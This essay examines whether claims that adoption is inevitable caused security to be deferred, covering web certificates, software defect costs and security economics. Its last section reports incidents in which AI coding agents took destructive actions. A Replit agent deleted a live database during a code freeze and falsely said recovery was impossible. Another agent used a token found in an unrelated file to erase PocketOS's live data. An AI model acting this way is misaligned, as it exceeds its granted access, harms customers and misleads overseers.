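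The cost column is the weakest part of this comparison, because totals exist mainly where one organisation paid and published the bill. When thousands of plant owners or website administrators each spend a few days on a repair, nobody adds up their time, so the costs of the most widely shared repairs are probably understated. Outside funding also continues, including €1 million that ISRG has received from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to prepare Let's Encrypt for post-quantum cryptography.

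### What separates the successes from the failures

Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027, which shows how quickly the web can now change. Nearly a quarter of unexpired web certificates depend on such a key, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). The plan followed a US government warning. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) interpreted that warning as a sign that elliptic curves of this size are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

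The change should still cause little disruption, because more than 99% of the affected certificates expire before the deadline and the replacements can come from authorities with other keys. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) gives three reasons the web can move this fast. Browser makers can set a date and enforce it, certificates are short-lived and mostly renew automatically, and every browser already accepts the alternatives.

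Fixes are easier to adopt when few organisations have to decide on them. Only eight of the 43 certificate authority owners in Chrome's programme have P-256 keys to replace, and about two-thirds of the affected certificates come from Google's own authority. The concentration of web traffic also helped encryption spread. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) found that, in one set of network traces from 2016, about 85% of encrypted data came from the 20 largest domains, and about 65% from Google and Facebook alone.

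Caller ID does not fit the pattern of fixes succeeding where a single authority can order them. American phone companies must sign the caller's number so that the receiving company can check it, and a governing body backed by the federal regulator could set a deadline for replacing P-256. But P-256 signatures are the only kind that the standard requires every company to support, so a company that switched on its own would send signatures that others might be unable to check. Sixteen of the system's 19 root keys also use P-256, and those keys expire in 2035 or later. Paper ballots are the opposite exception, because they replaced nearly all paperless voting machines even though no single authority could order the change.

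**Remote updates.** Valsorda advised non-specialists to "make sure you can update things". A device that cannot receive updates will keep trusting a certificate authority even after the authority's keys are stolen. This became a concern in October 2026, when a security researcher reported that private keys associated with the authority eMudhra had been compromised. Mangum (2026), in *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, thought that devices built on microcontrollers (very small computers) had probably escaped. Devices that had never trusted eMudhra did not need an update to remove it.

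Being able to update a system remotely does not by itself determine how well a fix goes. Amazon could have switched off its old way of handing out server credentials at any time, but doing so would have broken customers' programs. Fiat Chrysler had to post USB sticks to Jeep owners, yet the repair went reasonably well because the mobile network blocked the attackers' route for everyone.

Let's Encrypt, which automated the issuing of website certificates and made them free, is the best example of making the safe choice cheap. Before it opened, prices could discourage better cryptography. Aas and colleagues report that Symantec charged $597 a year more for a certificate with an elliptic-curve key than for one with an older type of key. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) says that Let's Encrypt was protecting more than 700 million websites by 2025, but that ISRG, the nonprofit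 that runs it, can't claim all the credit for the growth of encryption.

He is right to be cautious, because cheap certificates alone did not get sites to encrypt. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt*, a 2016 study from Carnegie Mellon University, found that only 54% of domains with the new certificates were using them. Almost a decade later, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Thompson and colleagues write that for many of these companies, switching was not especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Chrome's warnings gave them a reason to attend to it.

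A secure default usually applies only to new purchases. Amazon's 2023 change left existing storage buckets as they were, and the laws on camera passwords do nothing for cameras already installed. Browser makers can change the default on software people already have, but they have to introduce the change slowly enough that users do not turn it off. As DeBlasio and colleagues announced, Google first turned on its warning about unencrypted sites for more than a billion people who had chosen extra protection, then for everyone several months later.

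Weaknesses last longer in equipment that is rarely replaced. Most web certificates last 90 days, and no new one may last more than 200, so weak ones soon disappear without anyone having to find them. An industrial controller may run for 20 years. But quick replacement helps only if the replacement is better. Many of the television boxes in the Kimwolf botnet were cheap, recent products that had left the factory with an unprotected way in. Even a careful organisation can introduce a weakness by following a schedule it set earlier. The body that manages the top level of the domain name system intends to create its first P-256 key there on 30 April 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline, under a plan it wrote before the warnings.

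Microsoft could patch the flaw behind Code Red before the worm appeared because fixing a coding error did not require changing how web servers communicate. Modbus is insecure by design, so fixing it means changing what every other machine has to send. Plain HTTP was also insecure by design, but HTTPS has almost replaced it because site owners could add HTTPS while keeping HTTP for visitors with older browsers, and browsers already supported both.

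This suggests that whether one party can act alone and benefit at once explains more of the table than any other condition. Microsoft and website owners could, but owners of domain names and industrial controllers had to wait for others. Water companies are an exception. They can put a gateway in front of their controllers without waiting for anybody, but many have not, apparently for lack of money and staff.

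### The saying that late fixes cost 100 times more

Engineers often argue for early security by saying that a late fix costs 100 times as much as an early one. If that were generally true, few firms would have good reason to put security off. The claim goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, whose 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* plotted the cost of correcting an error at each stage of a project. His data came from large systems that IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies built in the 1970s.

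Boehm later qualified the figure. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during the requirements and design stage, but that the ratio is about 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They added that a good architecture lowers the ratio even in large systems by confining most fixes to small modules.

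TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports that Laurent Bossavit, author of *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, thinks Boehm misrepresented the few studies behind the original curve. Bossavit says one of them found a ratio of 2 to 1 in the opposite direction.

A second version of the saying is attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Synopsys, which has sold security-testing software, repeated it as fact in advice to customers. Bossavit traced this version in an online note, *Rubric*, to a textbook by Roger Pressman. Citing a set of 1981 course notes, Pressman gave the cost of correcting a design error as 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. The institute was a training programme for IBM's employees, not a research body, and the project data behind the figures, if there were any,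 are at least 45 years old.

*Degrees of intellectual dishonesty*, which Bossavit wrote as Morendil (2016), describes how later authors made the source sound more impressive. A 2014 conference paper attributed the figure to a 2009 finding by "researchers" at the institute, although IBM had stopped using the institute's name before 1982. A reader who had worked at the British computer maker ICL objected that internal reports from the period had shown ratios similar to Pressman's, and Bossavit asked to see those reports.

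The claim may still be true even though its source is doubtful. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 more recent software projects, from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded when they introduced each defect, when they removed it and how many minutes the work took. The researchers compared defects caught early with defects of the same origin caught later.

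The study found no general increase in the time needed to fix errors that were discovered later. The median design error took 11 minutes to fix in a design review and 14 minutes in acceptance testing, when users try out the finished program. For coding errors, the median rose from 10 minutes to 16. Requirements errors took 13 minutes at the start and 24 in system testing, but fix times varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was threefold, for planning errors that developers found when testing individual parts of the program.

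This is good evidence against a universal law, but it doesn't show that a firm can safely release first and repair later. The records stop before delivery, the stage at which Boehm's largest ratio applies. Most of the projects were small, with a median length of about two months, and about a quarter of the fixes only corrected documentation. Every team used the same disciplined method, which the employer of two of the researchers had developed. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases even before delivery, so finding none is informative.

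Other evidence suggests that the cost of fixing a mistake rises modestly with delay. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* analyses 7,000 defects and finds that fix time grew roughly with the square root of the number of stages between making a mistake and finding it. At that rate, an error found four stages late takes about twice as long to fix as one found one stage late. The programming newsletter Computer Things' _I ****ing hate Science_ (2021) rejects the IBM chart but tentatively concludes that design faults do cost more to fix late. In one study it cites, the problems that took six days or more to fix included clashes between features and poor system-wide performance.

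### Why a protocol is harder to fix than a program

All these studies measured the work of correcting a program. Once a protocol is running in millions of devices, writing the correction may be the smallest part of the job. Suppose engineers need 1,000 hours to write and test a secure version, and a technician needs half an hour to install it on each of a million devices. Installation then takes 500,000 hours, 500 times as long as writing and testing. If the devices can update themselves, most of that labour is unnecessary. A multiplier taken from other software projects could therefore be far too high or far too low.

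A company may pay for a new system for years before getting its full protection, because old and new devices have to keep working together during the changeover. Fixing a bug in one program seldom causes this delay, because the corrected program can usually exchange the same messages as before.

Menzies and colleagues allow for such cases, suggesting that the old rule may still hold for basic architecture. They compare it to the design of an aircraft carrier, which the builders must largely settle in advance, while programmers can revise the software for its radar displays later. Similarly, designers must largely decide at the start whether a protocol identifies the sender of a command, but they can change the colour of a warning on the operator's screen later. A firm can reasonably postpone the parts of its security work that it will be able to change on its own.

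### When deferring security pays

Better software can repay its extra cost even if no one attacks it. Boehm and Basili estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50% more to write but less to maintain, so it costs about the same over a typical lifetime as less dependable software. Their estimate leaves out the sales a firm loses while it does the extra work, which can easily determine whether the work is worthwhile.

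Consider a firm with a new product. Securing it before release would cost $1 million and delay sales worth $4 million to the firm, for a total of $5 million. If the firm releases the product now, there is a 50% chance that in year 5 it will have to pay for a $5 million retrofit and suffer $2 million in losses of its own. The firm uses a 10% discount rate, which means that it treats $1.61 in five years as worth $1 today. The expected cost of deferring is

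0.5 × ($5 million + $2 million) ÷ 1.1⁵ ≈ $2.2 million.

The firm therefore defers and expects to save $2.8 million. It would defer even if it were certain to need the retrofit, because $7 million in five years is worth only about $4.3 million today. The retrofit in the example costs five times as much as early security, the ratio that Boehm and Basili gave for small systems. The firm would choose early security only if the ratio were above about 14. At a ratio of 100, deferring would have an expected cost of about $32 million, far more than adding security early.

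Now suppose that the same failure would also do $10 million of harm to people outside the firm. With this external cost included, the expected cost of deferring is

0.5 × ($5 million + $2 million + $10 million) ÷ 1.1⁵ ≈ $5.3 million.

That is more than the $5 million cost of early security, so deferring would cost society more. But the margin is narrow, and deferring would be cheaper for society as well if the harm to others were less than about $9.1 million or the discount rate were more than about 11%.

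The example so far has counted the whole $4 million of delayed sales as a loss to society, but if rivals would supply the product anyway, most of that money goes to them. If they receive $3.5 million of it, early security costs society only $1.5 million, which is less than the $2.2 million expected cost of the retrofit and the firm's own losses. Society would then do better with early security even if a failure harmed nobody outside the firm. If a firm is right that "if we don't sell it, someone else will", a delay would hurt the firm but would probably cost everyone else very little.

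One firm's caution prevents less harm if its rivals' products are insecure, because attackers can use those instead. A requirement covering every seller would prevent more of the harm, and no firm would lose sales to a less careful competitor.

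## Was it the argument or the incentives?

The firm in the last example put off security because delay was the better choice on the figures. Its managers could make that choice without believing that anything was inevitable. Real companies may have made much the same calculation, and might have done so whatever anyone said about the future.

### The economics of insecurity

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to bad engineering. In one of his examples, American banks had to prove a customer wrong when the customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks spent more on security than American banks but suffered much more fraud. Anderson and Moore explain in *The Economics of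 Information Security* that British bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

For software, Anderson started from network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. Programmers write for the most popular computer, the extra programs attract more buyers, and the buyers attract more programmers. Customers also face lock-in, because changing to a rival means replacing programs and learning new ones. In one result from economic theory, a company's customers are worth as much to it as the total cost of their switching to a rival. A million customers who would each have to spend $200 to switch, for example, are worth $200 million to the company that signs them up first.

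Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so arriving early matters a lot. Anderson therefore called the attitude of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many of these markets.

Strict security could even make a product less attractive, because it makes other companies' programs harder to write. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) wrote that Microsoft neglected security in Windows because it had to win over developers to beat the Mac and OS/2, a rival operating system, not because its engineers were careless. Anderson and Moore write that companies in this position commonly ignore security at first, then add too much once they have won the market, to lock customers in.

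Buyers do little to correct this because they cannot judge security. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only the bad ones remain and the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends heavily on security is like the owner of a good car. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) still describes the software market this way, with vendors who want to release quickly and customers who want a low price.

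Finally, much of the harm falls on third parties. The economist Hal Varian observed that people might spend $100 on protecting their own computers but hardly $1 on stopping those computers from attacking Amazon. Sixteen years later, the owners of the cameras that Mirai infected had just as little reason to pay to stop their cameras from attacking others.

If this explanation is complete, claims that adoption was inevitable had no effect of their own. But they are hard to separate entirely from the incentives, because a firm has reason to race for a market only if it expects the market to be large. In 1995, Gates feared that Microsoft would never recover from a late start in file formats. This was a fear of lock-in, and it depended on his belief that the internet would grow. The question is whether calling adoption unstoppable had any effect beyond supporting such expectations.

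### Two other explanations

Designers may not have foreseen the threat. Anderson recalls that the early internet had no attacks because only academics could use it. Lack of foresight is a good explanation of why the original web and domain name system lacked protection, and of why Modbus controllers accept commands from anyone. It does not explain later decisions by people who had been warned or had written warnings themselves, as Gates did about downloaded code and the FTC's staff did about connected devices.

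A lack of tools might also explain the poor security, but engineers had at least one tool that companies lacked the incentive to use. Anderson showed how little testing can achieve in a large program. If a program has a million bugs and its defenders find 100,000 of them in a year, there is still only a 10% chance that they have found the particular bug an attacker has found. Engineers understood by the early 1970s that they could instead make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly. Anderson did not expect companies to do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write and drive developers away.

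Some security tools were missing, but others were available. Small websites had no free, automatic certificates until 2015, and the reviewers of SERVE, the Pentagon's internet voting project, knew of no way to protect a vote on an infected home computer. But Windows XP included a firewall before Microsoft turned it on by default, and a camera maker can give each camera its own password with existing technology.

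### Four tests

Evidence of four kinds would help to show whether the inevitability argument itself made a difference:

1. Stated reason. Someone who made the decision wrote at the time that security could wait because adoption was inevitable.
2. Overridden warning. The people deciding knew of a specific danger and set it aside for that reason.
3. Unexplained delay. The delay lasted longer than incentives, ignorance and missing tools can explain.
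4. Opposite result. People who held the same belief elsewhere did more about security.

The first three kinds of evidence support the view that the argument was a cause. Evidence of an opposite result weakens that view, because a belief that leads some people to hurry and others to take care cannot by itself explain why people hurried.

| Case | Stated reason | Overridden warning | Unexplained delay | Opposite result | Verdict |
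|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 1995–2002 | For features, not for delay | No evidence | No | Yes, in 2002 | Incentives (fairly strong) |
| Web encryption | No | No evidence | Some, from inattention | No clear example | Incentives and missing tools (strong) |
| Industrial control | No | Yes, but to meet a spending deadline | Unclear | No clear example | Old designs, cost and deadlines (moderate) |
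| Connected devices | Partly, by regulators | Partly, by regulators | No | Partly, in advice to companies | Incentives for makers (strong); argument may have influenced regulators (weak) |
| Cloud | Partly | Yes, because of existing use | Unclear | Partly, in FedRAMP | Both, but mainly incentives (moderate) |
| Internet voting | No | No, the warning prevailed | No | Yes | Argument did not prevail (strong) |

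A "no" in the first column is weak evidence, because companies seldom publish their reasons. Gates's memo is unusual because it is on the public record, as an exhibit in the Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft, according to The Register's *How Bill Gates discovered the Web* (1998). The makers of the cameras that Mirai infected may have written something similar that no outsider has read.

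Gates argued that Microsoft should add internet features because adoption was certain, and he asked for more security in the same memo. The timing of Microsoft's change also suggests that incentives mattered. By 2002 the case for believing in the internet was stronger than it had been in 1995, yet the company stopped work on Windows to look for flaws. Worms had made customers reconsider its web server, so ignoring security had become riskier for the business.

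Certificates cost money and visitors bore most of the harm, which explains the early delay in web encryption well. Anderson and Moore also explain why signed domain names and routes spread so slowly, since each organisation may wait for others to go first. They contrast these with SSH and IPsec, two security protocols that an organisation could benefit from adopting on its own. Cost can't explain why some websites stayed unencrypted for years after encryption became free, but Google found that their owners had mostly just neglected it.

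The smart-grid grants do not fit the usual economic explanation, because the Energy Department was not competing for a market. Its officials approved security plans that they knew were weak, and the department's inspector general partly blamed the rush to pay out the money. Officials with a spending deadline can evidently behave much like a company racing its competitors, particularly when someone else would bear the harm from a weak plan.

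A camera maker's incentives are enough to explain a shared password, because it saves the maker trouble and buyers cannot see it in the shop. The FTC's staff did not profit from selling cameras, so the argument is more likely to have influenced them. Their report opened with the forecast of 50 billion devices, but they called a law premature because the industry was young and promising, not because it was unstoppable. They also urged companies to build in security from the start.

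The best evidence that the argument mattered comes from the cloud. FedRAMP's reviewers approved Microsoft's GCC High despite their doubts, largely because agencies were already using it. The claim that the cloud was unstoppable had its effect earlier, when the government set deadlines for moving to the cloud and let agencies use services that were still under review.

There was also plenty of commercial pressure. A Justice Department official told ProPublica that Microsoft's representative had complained about the delay hampering the company's ability "to get this out into the market full sail". The department had its own stake in approval, because GCC High would have been costly to abandon and the department considered it better than the old government data centres. In a later article comparing the government's adoption of the cloud and of AI, ProPublica adds that FedRAMP approved the product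 partly because it lacked the resources to continue the review. The article also describes how Microsoft gave agencies a free security upgrade that would then have been expensive to replace with a competitor's. Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent government request.

Anderson warned in 2001 that a manufacturer that pays for its own security evaluation will look for the most lenient evaluator. Cloud companies hire and pay the firms that assess them for FedRAMP. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms Microsoft had used admitted privately that they could hardly get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

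Internet voting is the clearest example of the opposite result. Pentagon officials cancelled the SERVE project even though they still expected Americans to vote online eventually. They had no competitor to beat and no existing users to disappoint, so they had little to lose by acting on the warning.

The tests therefore favour incentives as the main cause. Executives who profit from an early release have a reason to go ahead whether or not they believe the technology is unstoppable. The argument is most likely to matter with regulators and customers who gain nothing from haste and so have to be persuaded.

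### The Senate hearings

Leach looked for this kind of influence in about 15 hours of testimony from the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, sorting passages of one to six lines into themes and quoting representative examples. The three main themes were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to uphold American values. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contrasted releasing AI gradually with building it in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once". Leach objects that this contrast assumes the technology will exist and leaves only how to release it to be decided.

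Leach also concludes that the logic of inevitability led Senator Richard Blumenthal to think that laws to slow AI or meaningfully shape it would not happen. The official transcript supports only the part about slowing it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), which records the hearing of July 2023, Blumenthal calls AI "an inexorable flow of development" and doubts that a pause will happen. But he also asks for a regulatory agency, licences for companies doing high-risk work, independent testing and "enforceable laws". He warns Congress not to repeat its mistake with social media, "which was to delay and disregard the dangers". A later statement from the Office of Senator Blumenthal sets out a framework with licensing and an independent oversight body.

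Senator Cory Booker reasoned the same way. According to the U.S. Senate transcript of the May 2023 hearing, he told Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, that "there's no way to stop this moving forward", and immediately asked about forming an agency. Marcus replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", meaning that the spread of today's AI does not settle whether anyone should build the next kind.

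Both senators therefore saw AI's advance as a reason to regulate it soon. But Leach has a point about the pause. Blumenthal dismissed the idea in one sentence, although some of the experts in front of him had called for a pause. The belief that AI was unstoppable may have narrowed the choices he considered without making him oppose regulation.

Altman's position changed more. In 2023 he urged Congress to create an agency that would license powerful models, but by May 2025 he was warning senators against rules that would slow American AI companies down (Fortune, 2025). He already treated AI's development as a given when he asked for licensing, so that belief alone cannot explain the change. At the last of the hearings, Blumenthal blamed incentives, saying that with billions of dollars and many careers at stake, "the incentives for a race to the bottom are overwhelming" (Tech Policy Press).

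A study of testimony can show which arguments people made in public and whether senators repeated them, but not whether a witness believed an argument, whether it changed a senator's mind, or whether any company postponed a safeguard because of it. Measuring persuasion would require knowing what the senators thought beforehand. Leach also set out to look for industry influence and did not count how often each theme appeared, so the quotations show only that the themes were present.

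*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) covers 14 texts by leading AI executives and investors. In 13 of them, the writer acknowledged a risk and then either justified it or offered a way to manage or resolve it that left faith in technology intact. The remaining writer acknowledged no concerns. Because the 13 can include texts that propose a technical fix, the figure doesn't separate writers who explain a danger away from those who offer a useful safeguard.

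### Two objections

These cases are famous failures, so they can't show how often inevitability arguments lead to insecure products. A fair estimate would have to include technologies that people called unstoppable and that caused no trouble, and nobody seems to have compiled such a list. It would also have to include products that nobody called inevitable, to see whether companies released those just as carelessly. Britain's cash machines suggest that companies can be careless without any claim of inevitability, as long as a rule makes customers pay for the losses.

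The choice of cases weakens the conclusions about causes less, because those rest on dates and documents within each case. If anything, it should have favoured the inevitability argument as an explanation, since people made confident forecasts in most of these cases. Even so, the documents seldom show anyone using a forecast to justify delaying security.

The other objection is that the promoters were mostly right. People adopted the web and the cloud, and they connected billions of devices, though more slowly than Ericsson and Cisco had predicted. But this record looks better than it should, because a list of technologies with serious security problems will mostly contain ones that people adopted. Other predictions of adoption failed, such as Gartner's forecast that all 50 states would have online voting by 2004.

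A correct forecast of adoption does not show that security could wait. Evans was right that people would connect a great many devices, and because they did, there were enough cameras with shared passwords to knock large websites offline.

Security did not stop people from adopting these technologies either. American banks were liable for disputed withdrawals and installed cash machines anyway. Companies kept using Windows after Microsoft turned on the firewall, and Amazon's storage after Amazon began blocking public access to new buckets by default. But Microsoft and Amazon had already won their markets by then, and Anderson and Moore would expect a company to start adding security at that point. Their success does not show that a small challenger could have added the same protections at the start without losing customers to a rival.

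## AI agents in live systems: the argument and the record so far

Microsoft and Amazon strengthened their default settings after they had won their markets. The companies that sell AI agents are still competing for theirs, so by Anderson and Moore's reasoning, security is likely to come second for now. Buyers have to decide how much production access to give an agent, meaning permission to read or change the live systems and data that an organisation and its customers depend on.

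### How an agent gets production access

A language model on its own only produces text. To build an agent, a developer writes a program that calls the model in a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a database search. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, and the program carries out the request and sends back the result. The loop ends when the model's output indicates that the task is finished. If a shop owner asks an agent why orders are failing, for example, the agent might read an error log, change a setting and place a test order before anyone looks at what it has done.

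To act on another system, an agent needs a credential, often a token that works like a password. An agent that runs under an engineer's own login can usually do whatever the engineer can. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through this inherited access. A company can instead give the agent its own account with fewer permissions, or a connection that offers only certain tools. Railway, which hosts other companies' software, has such a connection. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the customer logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and that the agent's token soon expires. An agent can also find a token that someone has left in a file.

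The system that receives an agent's command checks the token, not the reason for the command. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) therefore distinguishes what an agent is allowed to do from what it can do. An instruction such as "change nothing in the live system" makes a harmful command less likely, but an agent cannot make the change with a read-only token.

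An agent that can only read cannot damage a live system, but it can leak what it reads, especially if an outsider has planted instructions in the material (prompt injection). A company cannot take back a customer list once it has leaked. For agents that can make changes, the important distinction is between changes that someone can undo, such as an edit to a document with a saved history, and those that no one can, such as erasing the only copy of a database.

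Whether a command is reversible can depend on how it is sent. Until April 2026, a Railway customer who deleted stored data through the company's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. A program that sent the same command through Railway's API, the interface that other software uses, erased the data immediately.

### Who says adoption is unstoppable

In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared AI to the internet, as described in Gates's 1995 memo. "I think it's as big," he told Bloomberg, according to *By invoking the legendary 1995 ‘tidal wave’ memo* (Robison, 2023). One difference, he said, was that nobody yet knew AI's real impact. His claim was about AI's importance, and he drew no conclusion from it about security.

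Other executives have made firmer predictions, mainly about jobs. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, cut nearly half its workforce in early 2026, and that Dorsey said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in a memo that the company would need fewer of them because of AI. Neither prediction implies that security can wait, but someone has to check what agents do, and a company that cuts staff in expectation of AI has fewer people to do it.

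Amazon has also promoted adoption. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the company set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. A company that sets such a target is at least partly choosing how much it uses AI.

Many people start from the same prediction and conclude that controls are urgent, as Senators Blumenthal and Booker did at the 2023 hearings. *AI Slowdown Debate Leaves Security Teams With a Bigger Problem* (Underhill, 2026) argues that security teams have to secure the agents already at work in their organisations while AI leaders debate whether to slow down. *CISOs Race to Control AI Agents Without Destroying Their Value* (Townsend, 2026) reports that corporate security chiefs are trying to limit agents with too many permissions without making them useless. Executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security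 Teams* (Alspach, 2026) said businesses could no longer assume that an AI provider's built-in safeguards would be enough. Those executives work for companies that sell technology and security services, so they profit if customers agree.

Just after an agent erased a customer's database, Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, wrote that people handing agents control of everything is "the new reality". He concluded that destructive actions should be slow and easy to undo.

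As with the earlier technologies, hardly anyone argues openly that agents should be deployed first and secured later. The nearest thing is an admission in an Amazon briefing note about outages, which listed among the contributing factors new uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established" (Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026)). The note suggests that some engineers were using the tools before Amazon had worked out how to do so safely, but not that anyone had justified this by calling AI unstoppable.

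### How widely companies use agents

It is hard to find reliable figures for late 2026 on how many organisations have AI agents that can change their live systems, and how many of those have a person approve each change. A useful survey would put both questions to a representative group of organisations. The NCSC's figure for unapproved AI tools is not a substitute, because it includes chatbots that cannot change any work systems.

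Roytburg reports Anthropic research which found that in March 2026 AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and mathematics, but that only about 33% were being automated. These figures are a rough guide, since Anthropic sells AI tools and many of the tasks involve no live system. Use has probably grown since March. But Anthropic attributed the gap partly to legal constraints and difficulties inside institutions, which suggests that companies do not automate work simply because a model can do it.

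### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, a service that builds programs from a user's description. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

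When Lemkin asked the agent about recovery, he got the reply that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data anyway, and Replit confirmed that it had come from a backup, according to SFist (2025). The agent's replies also included an account of panic and the phrase "a catastrophic failure on my part". Such confessions are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model generates them the same way as its other text, and the reply about recovery was false.

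The details come mostly from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted live data, which he wrote "should never be possible". That weekend Replit began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. It also announced a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Software teams had kept test and live data apart long before AI agents existed, so Replit could have made separation the default from the start.

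Lemkin praised the changes. He expected adoption but did not conclude that businesses should already rely on the tools. He told Fortune that software built this way would eventually be good enough for many commercial uses, "but we're not quite there today".

### Amazon's disputed outages

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by The Standard, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. The newspaper cited four unnamed people as its sources. TechRadar says the AI tools had the same permissions as staff, and that the engineers had not needed the usual second approval.

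Amazon replied that "user error" caused the outage, specifically a misconfigured role, or set of permissions. It said the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon also called AI's involvement a coincidence and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. A senior AWS employee quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* described two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

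Both accounts of the December outage can be true. The agent could make the change because someone had given it too much access, and a person with the same access could have done the same. Amazon's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, so it evidently thought a second person should have been involved. The disagreement over the other outage is harder to settle. Amazon calls the report that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder quotes a narrower denial, that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

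Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. During one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. Roytburg reports that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

Amazon said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that AI tools played a part in only one, in which an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, the tool contributed to an incident without needing production access, because the engineer already had it, so limiting an agent to reading and giving advice removes only part of the risk.

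### PocketOS, April 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 is the deletion of a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder and its hosting company both published accounts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, dates the deletion to 24 April.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a login problem stopped it. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the problem. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

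Crane had created the Railway token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. It could do anything in the customer's account. Crane complains that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab says Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process of creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. A narrower token might not have been enough, since Crane also wanted tokens limited to particular operations, so that one made for web addresses could not delete anything.

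Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on backups. Crane wrote that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether the data could be recovered. Railway eventually recovered all of it, which Tom's Hardware also reported.

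Meanwhile, much of the harm fell on PocketOS's customers. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. The rental companies had not chosen to use Cursor or Railway, and the drivers had probably never heard of PocketOS.

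Railway then extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Crane also blames Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and says his own project had explicit safety rules. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he wrote, referring to the standing instructions a model receives.

### Other cases from 2026

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a different website to AWS when the agent erased his live course platform, including years of data. The agent ran Terraform, a program that can create or destroy an entire set of servers, networks and databases. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove.

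Tom's Hardware blames poor supervision and reports that Claude had advised against putting both sites on the same infrastructure. Grigorev had thought separate setups were not worth the trouble or expense. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he got the database back and now pays 10% more for AWS.

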